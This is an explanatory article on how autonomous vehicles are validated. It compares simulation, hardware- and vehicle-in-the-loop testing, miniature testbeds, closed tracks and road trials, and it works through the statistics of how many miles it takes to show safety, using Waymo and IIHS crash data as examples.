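# Simulation, miniature testbeds and road trials: the trade-offs in validating autonomous vehicles

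## What is being tested, and what are the ways to test it?

An autonomous vehicle is one with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving. Robotaxis and driverless trucks are familiar examples. Many ordinary cars have more limited automation that steers or brakes while a person keeps watch. SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full), and the term ADS covers levels 3 to 5. Under UN Regulation 171, only an ADS may let the driver disengage from driving, because only an ADS can manage every situation reasonably expected in its intended conditions without further input.

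Before an autonomous vehicle carries the public, its developer has to gather evidence that it drives safely. The evidence can come from computer simulation, model cars on model roads, full-size vehicles on private tracks, and driving in ordinary traffic. No single method is the cheapest, most repeatable, broadest and most lifelike, so developers combine them.

### Inside the system

An ADS repeats a series of tasks many times a second. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) measure the surroundings, and perception software identifies lanes, vehicles and people in the measurements. Localization software estimates where the vehicle is and how it is moving. Prediction software estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, braking and accelerator commands.

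In a modular design, such as the open-source ADS Autoware, separate components do these jobs and pass their results along. In an end-to-end design, a neural network maps sensor data directly to driving commands, as NVIDIA's Dave-2 does with camera images. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested one system of each kind because developers and researchers use both. In hybrid designs, a learned network replaces only part of the chain.

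With a modular ADS, a tester can give the planner a list of objects ("pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, walking left") without using the cameras. A fully end-to-end network has no such entry point, so the tester has to supply images. The design also affects what a tester can learn from a failure. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), a report for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, separates black-box from white-box testing. A black-box tester puts an obstacle in the road and checks only whether the vehicle avoids it safely. A white-box tester also measures the range at which the software detected the obstacle, whether it classified the obstacle correctly, and how quickly it reacted. Those measurements are easier to get from a modular system, which has intermediate results to record.

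An ADS has to work only within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer intends it to handle. An ODD might be city streets below 50 km/h, by day or night but not in snow. Thorn and colleagues sort ODD conditions into six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. Tests have to cover the whole ODD, but its limits can be hard to define. Rain, for example, varies continuously from drizzle to downpour, and the developer must decide how much of that range to include.

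### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether an ADS meets its specification, and validation checks whether it is safe enough for its intended use. Suppose a specification requires the car to stop from 40 km/h for any pedestrian who comes into view 30 metres ahead. A thousand successful stops would be good evidence that the car meets this requirement, but not that the requirement is right for a street where parked vans hide people until they are 10 metres away. At 40 km/h, even with a half-second reaction and hard braking on dry asphalt, a car needs about 15 metres to stop. A safe car would have to slow down before it reaches the van, so a car could meet a specification that omits this and still be dangerous.

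*A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) defines testing as the creation of objective evidence for both purposes. Each test case consists of a scenario and at least one evaluation criterion. A scenario describes the road, the conditions, the other road users and their movements over time. A criterion might be that the car does not touch a pedestrian, or that it starts to brake within a set time.

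### One pedestrian, eight tests

In one test scenario, a car is driving down a street at 40 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van parked at the kerb. A developer can stage this in at least eight ways, which differ in what is physically present.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, needed a way to describe such differences when they mapped 235 studies. They split every test set-up into six components:

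- scenario, here in a narrow sense: the fixed features of the road, and the weather and light;
- actors: other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and how they behave;
- perception: the sensing, and the observations that reach the ADS;
- localization: the estimate of the vehicle's own position and state;
- actuation: steering, brakes, throttle and the vehicle's physical motion;
- ECU/control: the driving software and the computer that runs it (an ECU is an electronic control unit).

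In *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021) classify each component of a test setup separately because the usual names of test methods do not specify which parts are real. Besides "real" and "simulated", they use "emulated" for physical stand-ins, such as a car-shaped balloon, artificial rain, or a robot that turns the steering wheel.

Log replay is the simplest of the eight methods. The developer runs new software on sensor data recorded during an earlier drive. If the test car passed a van as a pedestrian stepped out, for example, the developer can check when the new software detects the pedestrian. The data come from a real street and a real person, but the recording is fixed. If the new software would have braked half a second sooner, the recording still shows the street from the old car's position, and from that moment it no longer matches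 what the new software would have sensed. In a closed-loop test, the actions of the ADS change what it senses next. The other seven methods can all be run as closed-loop tests.

Software-in-the-loop (SiL) testing runs the real driving software in a fully simulated vehicle and world. The simulator generates camera images and lidar points of the street, and the driving software returns a brake command. A mathematical model of the car then computes how much it slows, and the simulator draws the next image from the car's new position. A tester can make a pedestrian step out when the car is exactly 15 metres away, then repeat the run at 14 metres. The models vary in detail. Steimle and colleagues give the example of a test bench with two models of vehicle motion, a simple single-track model, which merges the left and right wheels, and a more complex double-track model. The simple model may be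 good enough for one test case but not for another.

In hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) testing, one or more physical parts are connected to the simulation. Often the part is the computer that will go into the car, so the developer can check that it finishes its calculations in time. It can also be a radar or a set of brakes. Thorn and colleagues describe a heavy truck's air-brake system on a static stand, which receives brake signals from a virtual ADS so that engineers can measure its actual response. In the case of the pedestrian behind the van, a test like this would measure the delay before the brakes take effect, which could determine whether the vehicle stops in time, while the street and the pedestrian remained simulated.

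In vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) testing, a complete physical vehicle moves while its ADS receives simulated input instead of real sensor data. The vehicle may stand on rollers or drive on an empty track. On the track, the van and the pedestrian exist only in the simulator, but the car brakes with real tyres on real asphalt. A positioning system tracks the car's position, and the simulator moves its virtual copy to match. In AD-VILS, a ViL platform among the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, the actuation, localization and computer are physical, while the traffic and perception inputs are simulated.

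In a mixed-reality test, software inserts virtual objects into data from real sensors. For example, a van can be real and the pedestrian behind it virtual, but it is difficult to make the van hide the pedestrian correctly. In their 2025 experiments with a model car, Lambertenghi and colleagues merged real and virtual depth measurements by keeping the nearer value at each pixel. Under this rule, the van hides the pedestrian until the pedestrian walks clear of it. An ordinary camera image contains no depth, so the simulator needs the van's position and shape to remove the hidden part of the pedestrian. Otherwise, the pedestrian would appear in front of the van. Awan reported in *Waabi launches mixed reality testing to support AV safety development* (2025) that Waabi, a developer of driverless trucks, launched a full-size version of the method in July 2025. The company says it alters the sensor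 data within a few milliseconds on the vehicle's onboard computer.

A miniature testbed consists of model cars, typically between a tenth and a twenty-fourth of full size, that drive themselves on a model road with tracking and communications. A figurine on a motorised carriage can play the pedestrian. The car in the 2025 experiments carried a camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 metres, and one of its tracks measured 4 by 4 metres. Four motion-capture cameras around the track located the car 100 times a second, and the driving software ran on a nearby workstation. The sensing and motion were therefore physical, but the car relied on outside equipment for its position and computing. Whether a model car counts as "real" depends partly on the definition. The 2026 mapping study classifies small-scale cars as real vehicles. Under Steimle and colleagues' definitions, a model car that stands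 in for a full-size one is at best emulated, and only if it behaves equivalently in the respects that matter to the test.

In a closed-track test, a full-size vehicle drives on a private proving ground among staged road users. The other vehicles are real, but the pedestrian is usually a dummy on a moving platform, because the test could injure a person. *Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing* (Antkiewicz et al., 2020) reports six scenario-based tests of a University of Waterloo vehicle on a closed course, in simulation and in mixed reality, involving pedestrians, other vehicles and debris on the road. It treats closed-course testing with real actors and with dummies as two separate methods, since a dummy may look different to a radar or a camera and does not hesitate, speed up or jump back as a person might.

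The last method is the on-road trial, in which a full-size vehicle drives in public traffic, with or without a safety driver (a trained person who supervises and takes over when needed). All six components are real, but the developer can no longer arrange the scenario. For example, to see how the car responds when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the developer has to wait for this to happen in traffic, and it will involve someone who hasn't agreed to be part of a test.

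| Method | Scenario (road, weather) | Actors | Perception | Localization | Actuation | ECU/control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Absent | Real software, any computer |
| SiL | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real software, substitute computer |
| HiL (car's computer on a bench) | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real |
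| ViL (empty track) | Real surface, simulated street | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Real | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real van, virtual pedestrian | Real data with insertions | Real | Real | Real |
| Miniature testbed | Model road | Models | Real, small sensors | Often external tracking | Model car | Onboard computer or workstation |
| Closed track | Real, private | Real van, dummy | Real | Real | Real | Real |
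| Public road | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real |

### Cost, repeatability, test volume and fidelity

Before the first test, the developer pays a fixed cost, F, for work such as building the simulator, equipping the vehicle or renting the track. Each test then costs a further c, so a programme of n tests costs F + nc. To take invented figures, if a simulator costs $1,000,000 to build and $1 per run, while a track programme costs $100,000 to set up and $1,000 per run, the simulator becomes cheaper overall after about 900 tests. Simulated parts are not always cheaper than physical ones, and Steimle and colleagues object to a diagram in earlier work because it implies that cost always rises from simulated to emulated to real parts.

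Repeatability is how closely the results agree when the same test is run again in the same set-up. One way to measure it is to run the pedestrian scenario 20 times and look at the spread in the car's stopping position. On a track, wind, tyre temperature and the timing of the dummy all add to the spread. Simulators are usually more repeatable, but some give different results on identical runs, which software engineers call flakiness. High repeatability doesn't show that a test is accurate, because a simulator with a wrong model of the brakes can give the same wrong answer every time.

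Test volume is the number and variety of situations tested. Variety matters as well as number, because a million runs of one van and one pedestrian at one speed cover very little. The pedestrian's speed, the size of the van, the light and the wetness of the road can each take many values, and every combination is a possible test, so the total grows quickly. Steimle and colleagues cite a calculation by Amersbach that found 10³¹ possible test cases for one set of scenarios, and still 120 million after applying a method to reduce them. They warn that such figures rest on many assumptions, but 120 million tests are more than any track could run.

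Fidelity is how accurately a test set-up reproduces a stated property of the real vehicle or world. The property must be stated because a set-up can reproduce one property well and another poorly, so the methods can't be ranked from least to most realistic overall. Log replay gives the ADS real sensor data but no way to affect the outcome. It is the better choice for testing whether the software can detect a half-hidden person in low sun. ViL combines real braking with artificial images, which makes it more suitable for testing whether the car stops in time. A miniature car has real camera noise but the wrong mass and tyres. *Simulation to Reality* (Klüner, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) presents the choice of method as mainly a trade-off between realism and cost, with simulation the cheapest, full-size vehicles the most realistic and miniature cars in between. That is a fair first sketch,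 but it treats realism as a single quantity.

How much fidelity a test needs depends on the claim it has to support. Steimle and colleagues therefore refer to "sufficiently valid" results, arguing that no simulation model is absolutely valid. Regulators have taken up the same concern. UN News (2026) reported that new international rules require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria.

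Other lists of criteria are longer, such as the eight used by Antkiewicz and colleagues, which include the safety of the test itself and the need for access to the internals of the ADS. Safety is more a limit than a score, because some tests are too dangerous to run whatever their other merits. Access matters most to outsiders. A laboratory that cannot feed data into a manufacturer's ADS cannot run a ViL or mixed-reality test on it, but can still test the car on a track with a dummy. The ratings below are relative, and a particular set-up may do better or worse.

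| Method | Fixed cost | Cost per extra test | Repeatability | Test volume | Most faithful in | Least faithful in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Low, once a fleet has recorded data | Very low | Very high | Large, but only past events | Sensor data | Consequences of the ADS's actions |
| SiL | Medium to high | Very low | High, barring flakiness | Very large | Driving software | Sensor data, vehicle motion |
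| HiL | Medium to high | Low | High | Large, but in real time | The part on the bench | Everything still simulated |
| ViL | High | Medium | Medium to high | Medium | Braking and steering | Sensor data |
| Mixed reality | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Sensor background, vehicle motion | Inserted objects |
| Miniature testbed | Low to medium | Low | Medium to high | Medium | Physical delays and sensor noise | Full-size mass, tyres and surroundings |
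| Closed track | High | High | Medium | Small | Vehicle and sensors | Behaviour of other road users |
| Public road | High | High, if the event is rare | Low | Many kilometres, few rare events | All six components | Coverage of rare events |

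## How many road miles would it take to show that a vehicle is safe?

Public-road driving is the only one of the eight methods in which every component is real, so the most direct way to show that a vehicle is safe would be to drive it in traffic for long enough and count its crashes. But serious crashes are rare per mile. In the United States in 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A test fleet could therefore go for years without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than the drivers around it.

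### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a vehicle has a fixed chance r of failing in each mile, where a failure might be a fatal crash. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − r, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is small, this is very close to e⁻ʳⁿ.

Now suppose a fleet has driven n miles with no failure, and a tester wants to rule out a failure rate of r or worse. At a rate of r, so clean a record would turn up with probability e⁻ʳⁿ. The tester needs that probability to be no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Setting e⁻ʳⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the zero-failure bound:

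n = −ln(1 − C) / r

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This is about three times the average distance between deaths at that rate, which is 92 million miles. The multiplier is −ln(0.05), or about 3.

Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, published the best-known version of this calculation in *Driving to Safety* in 2016. They imagined 100 autonomous cars driving around the clock, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need 12.5 years to drive the required distance. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

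The distance depends on how confident the tester wants to be. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components. That level would cut the distance to 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to 422 million. The year from which the rate is taken matters less. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of about 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the distance for 95% confidence to 224 million miles.

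The same formula appears in ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that can arise even when no part of the vehicle is broken. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, the tester fixes the distance in advance, and the vehicle fails if a single hazardous event occurs before the end. The tester can't then keep driving to improve the average, because that would give unsafe vehicles a second chance to pass. A tester could decide at the outset to allow one death, but the test would then have to cover 435 million miles. If the tester instead planned for 275 million miles, saw a death and only then extended the test to 435 million, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

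A fleet that is safer than human drivers can still fail to complete 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of succeeding, and one with a tenth of the human rate would still fail about one time in four. That distance is the minimum a developer would need to drive, and it is enough only if there are no deaths.

### Measuring a rate, or an improvement

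No fleet will have a perfect record forever, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles are needed to measure a death rate with reasonable precision. The random variation in a count of x rare events is about √x, so the relative error shrinks only as 1/√x. To get within 20% of the true rate at 95% confidence, a tester would have to record about 96 deaths, which is (1.96/0.2)². At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the imaginary fleet.

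Showing that the vehicles are better than human drivers can take longer still. If r₀ is the human rate and r₁ the vehicles' true rate, the distance needed is approximately

n = r₁ × [(z₁ + z₂) / (r₀ − r₁)]²

where z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ sets the chance that the test will detect a real improvement. With z₂ at zero that chance is even, and a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers needs about 5 billion miles. For an 80% chance, z₂ is 0.842 and the distance rises to 11 billion miles, or 518 years. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years, a requirement that Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

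These figures are large because the formula divides by the square of the difference being tested, so small differences take far more miles to detect than large ones. Suppose the vehicles cause 80% fewer deaths. A test of 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would hold the error rate at 5%, and the vehicles would have about an 87% chance of passing. A fleet of 100 cars would still need 26 years to drive that far, but fleets have grown. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, was driving more than 4 million miles a week by March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and at that pace would cover the distance in under three years.

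### Why injuries can be judged sooner

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up faster. Waymo's public safety dashboard gives crash rates for human drivers in the areas where its cars drive. Per million miles, these are 0.21 for crashes that cause a serious injury or death, 1.61 for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deploys, and 3.77 for crashes with any reported injury. The distances below come from putting these rates into the same three formulas, at 95% confidence.

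| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles with no event | Miles to measure the rate within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement (80% chance of detection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Serious-injury or fatal crash | 0.21 | 14 million | 457 million | 589 million |
| Airbag crash | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 60 million | 77 million |
| Any-injury crash | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 25 million | 33 million |

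The top row counts people killed on all US roads, while the others count crashed vehicles on city streets, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The differences are still large. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 could drive the zero-event distance for serious injuries in eight months and the distance for airbag crashes in one month.

Researchers choose outcomes that they have enough miles to test. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes because 56.7 million miles were enough for statistical tests on them. But a low injury rate doesn't establish a low death rate. An ADS might avoid nearly all the ordinary collisions that cause minor injuries and still have a rare fault that appears only at high speed.

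### What the mileage has shown so far

In September 2026 Waymo updated its dashboard to cover the 271.3 million miles its vehicles had driven through June with no human driver on board. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By its count, its vehicles had 95% fewer serious-injury or fatal crashes, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer injury crashes. The last figure amounts to 841 fewer crashes, an estimate that depends on the human benchmark.

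The reductions vary with the type of crash. These are the figures for crashes with any reported injury:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
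| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Earlier releases gave similar overall results. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes after 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer after 220 million. Both reported an 82% injury reduction.

Waymo wrote all of those analyses, so a study from outside the company is especially useful. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with the crash reports that companies must file with the regulator NHTSA. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which the automation wasn't driving, which left 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would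 have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even though they counted every "maybe" as a yes.

Sixty-four of those crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The study also helps explain Waymo's rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, and the 40% reduction could be due to chance.

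Austin looked different, with 3.6 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for human drivers. But Waymo's rate comes from two crashes in only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag's mileage figure. That is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, which is too wide a range to show whether Waymo was better or worse than Austin's drivers. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

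The precision of the comparison depends on Waymo's 64 crashes, whose standard error is about 12%, because the human count of 900,509 has almost no random error. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* questions whether anyone can compare Waymo's 50 million miles with the 222 billion that human drivers covered, but the imbalance is not a problem in itself. Many more or far fewer human miles would hardly change the width of the confidence interval. Sixty-four crashes are plenty to establish an overall difference of 68%, but too few to estimate the rates of rarer types precisely. For example, the study counted three crashes with cyclists, which gives a rate 19% above the human one, with an interval from 62% below to more than three times as high.

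### Disputes about the human benchmark

A comparison with human drivers also requires an accurate human crash rate, and many human crashes are never recorded. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property are not reported to police. Robotaxi companies have to report far smaller incidents, and their cars' sensors record them. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and the 82% reduction would become about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury and airbag crashes, which probably understates its advantage on those measures.

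Matching the roads makes a bigger difference. Both Waymo and IIHS leave out freeways, but IIHS averages over a whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. For San Francisco, IIHS puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo puts it at 6.71. An earlier version of Waymo's dashboard gave 7.91, which presumably fell because the fleet spread into quieter districts. IIHS also counts fewer Waymo crashes as injury crashes, since it leaves out cases such as someone complaining of pain but leaving the scene. Across all cities, the two differences nearly cancel. IIHS finds that Waymo's cars have 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (0.28 against 1.49 per million miles), and Waymo finds 82% fewer (0.67 against 3.77). This agreement makes the relative reduction more believable than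 either pair of rates.

Neither comparison fully adjusts for the kind of street or the time of day. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) calls it unexpected that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. The cars may be worse at night, or robotaxis may just do more of their driving then. No one has published the mileage by light conditions needed to tell which explanation is right.

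A different kind of mismatch comes from counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company's records follow its own vehicles, so they should be compared with the human rate per vehicle. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the lower figure would make a fleet that matches human drivers appear to crash about 1.7 times as often as they do.

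Waymo's crash counts and the human benchmark both include every crash, regardless of fault. This is reasonable for measuring the effect on road safety, and it captures crashes in which a car brakes oddly and provokes another driver into hitting it, but it is less useful for determining who caused the crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Liability insurance claims are another source of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study by Di Lillo and colleagues that found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, 88% and 92% below the human rates.

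Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Often having no one in the car to hurt could lower the injury figures, but it can't explain most of the reduction, because airbags deploy with or without passengers and airbag crashes are down by a similar amount.

The choice of human drivers for comparison is also debatable. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Beating the average is enough to show that replacing typical driving reduces crashes, but an attentive, sober driver would be harder to beat. The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and has since risen.

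For deaths, the comparison remains weak. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes for Waymo's driverless cars and 4,895 fatal-crash involvements for human drivers. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time by chance. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is about six. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it says it has too few miles for a significant result. It reports about three crashes in its combined category of serious-injury or fatal crashes, excluding cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report. With six fatal crashes expected, zero would be strong evidence of an improvement, but three would not.

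### When the software, the city or the car changes

The formulas treat a fleet's miles as repeated trials with the same overall failure rate. The rate can vary from road to road, but the mix of conditions has to stay the same. Suppose a hypothetical car is 50 times as likely to crash in heavy rain as in dry weather, and 1% of its miles are in heavy rain. Its overall crash rate is about 1.5 times its dry rate. In a city where 10% of its miles are in heavy rain, the same car with the same software would crash at 5.9 times its dry rate, which is about four times as many crashes per mile.

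The number of crashes can also rise while the rate falls. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew but that crashes per mile declined. Even a crash rate, if averaged over several years, does not describe any particular version of the cars.

Software updates raise a harder problem, because each release can change the failure rate. Jang, who studies how insurers should price the risk, describes every release as a discontinuous change in that risk. On a strict view, a developer has to restart the count with each release. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would cover the zero-event distance for airbag crashes in about three days and for serious-injury crashes in less than four weeks, but it would need 69 weeks for deaths. A company that updates its software more often than every 69 weeks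 will never complete the count for deaths on any one version.

Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It points out that recent driving dominates the total, and that dividing the data would leave too few miles for statistical tests. More than a third of its 271 million miles were indeed driven in the first half of 2026. But a pooled average can hide a bad release, especially a recent one with few miles.

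Jang proposes a compromise between starting again and pooling everything. The model gives the crash rate a shared baseline, then adjusts it for the city, the software version and the combination of the two. The estimate for each city is a weighted average of its own record and the shared one, with more weight on its own record as more crashes are observed there. When Jang applied the method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, the weights on the cities' own records ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so every city's estimate depended more on the shared record than on its own. Sharing data this way is sensible when versions and cities resemble each other. It helps least when an update introduces a new fault in a rare situation, which is the case a safety assessor most needs to catch.

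Waymo's ODD and vehicles are changing as well. In July and August 2026, Waymo announced preparations for driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, upcoming driverless tests on Dallas freeways, and supervised testing of a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. The 271 million miles come from surface streets in five metropolitan areas with little snow, so they are little evidence of safety in a Denver winter and no evidence of safety on freeways. TechSpot also reported that Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones, a fault that might not have appeared in any number of miles on city streets.

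One company's safety record also can't be applied to another. In the same federal reports, the IIHS researchers found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in 2023. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles.

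### Evidence that arrives after deployment

Almost all of this evidence dates from after Waymo began carrying the public. In 2020, the year it opened its driverless service in Phoenix, its cars covered 74,000 miles there without a human driver. If they had injured no one, the zero-failure bound would have shown only that their injury-crash rate was below about 40 per million miles, which is about 20 times Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix.

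Safety drivers let a developer drive many more miles before launch, but the resulting safety record reflects the performance of both the car and the safety driver. When a safety driver intervenes, engineers have to estimate whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

Waymo describes its crash rates as a retrospective check on its earlier decisions to let vehicles onto the road, not as the reason for them. It bases those decisions on a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe). A good record gives some reason to trust the process behind those decisions, and so to trust the next release that goes through it. This evidence about the new release is indirect, and a company launching its first service doesn't have it.

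A developer could try to collect the evidence by putting a large fleet on the road early, but the public would bear the risk. If the vehicles turned out to be only as safe as average human drivers, 275 million miles of testing would kill three people on average. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other evidence, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios. They think even this may not prove the vehicles safe before launch, so they recommend starting with limited pilot services, under rules that regulators revise as results come in.

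## What does simulation make cheap, and what does it leave out?

One computer can simulate a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van ten thousand times in a week without anyone getting hurt. Testers can also choose rare and dangerous situations that a test fleet might not meet for years. But every result depends on how well the simulator's models represent the street, the sensors, the car and the people. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways these models can mislead. A simulation that is easier than real driving hides real failures and gives false confidence, while one that exaggerates the difficulty produces false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults the car doesn't have.

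### One step of a closed-loop simulation

A simulator advances time in small steps. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, used steps of 0.05 seconds in CARLA, a free driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine. At that length, a ten-second scenario takes 200 steps. Suppose a step begins with the car travelling at 40 km/h, 15 metres from the pedestrian.

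1. The simulator holds the world state, which is a record of where every object is, which way it faces and how fast it is moving.
2. From the world state it renders sensor data, such as a camera image of the street and the lidar points that would bounce off the van and the pedestrian.
3. The driving software processes these data as it would on the road and returns a command, in this case to brake hard.
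4. A vehicle model works out the effect of the command. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car slows from 11.1 to 10.7 metres per second and moves forward 55 centimetres.
5. Behaviour models move everyone else. The pedestrian may walk on or hesitate, and a driver behind may brake.

The new positions become the world state for the next step. When the run ends, the tester applies a pass criterion. In one scenario in *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), the car fails if it comes within a metre of a crossing pedestrian while still moving.

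Every stage simplifies something. A common vehicle model is the bicycle model (the single-track model mentioned earlier), which in its simplest form turns the car at a rate of (v/L) × tan δ, where v is the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the angle of the front wheels. The formula leaves out tyre grip, so a simulated car can take a bend of 10-metre radius at 40 km/h, which requires a sideways acceleration of more than 12 metres per second squared. Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt can provide about 8, so a real car would slide off the road.

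Some simulators skip the second stage and give the planner the true position of every object. This saves a lot of computing, but the test can't show whether the camera would have missed a pedestrian in low sun. The fifth stage is also often crude. In the CARLA experiments by Chance and colleagues, cars and pedestrians followed paths made of fixed points 10 centimetres apart. A pedestrian on a fixed path walks into the side of a stationary car instead of stopping as a real one would.

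### Hand-built, reconstructed and learned worlds

In the CARLA simulator, designers build the streets, vehicles and people as 3D models, and testers choose the weather, traffic lights and traffic. Because the simulator stores the exact position of everything, it can measure the distance between the car and a pedestrian without error. But someone has to build each street, and the camera images look somewhat artificial.

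Developers with a fleet can start from recorded drives instead. The simplest approach is log replay, in which the surrounding traffic moves exactly as recorded and can't react to what the new software does. Suppose the recorded car kept going at 40 km/h, with another car 7 metres behind it. The new software brakes gently, at 4 metres per second squared. Two seconds later it is 8 metres behind its recorded position, and the following car has driven a metre into its boot. The crash is a false alarm, because a real driver would probably have slowed down. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives this inability to react as the reason replay is insufficient.

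A developer can replace the recorded drivers with models that react to the car. The sensor data must also change to match the car's new position, and one way to do this is to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions. Gaussian splatting, for example, represents a street as a cloud of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. A simulator can then draw the street from a slightly different position. If the car moves further from the recorded route, the simulator has to draw surfaces that the original cameras never captured, such as the far side of a van, and the image becomes badly distorted.

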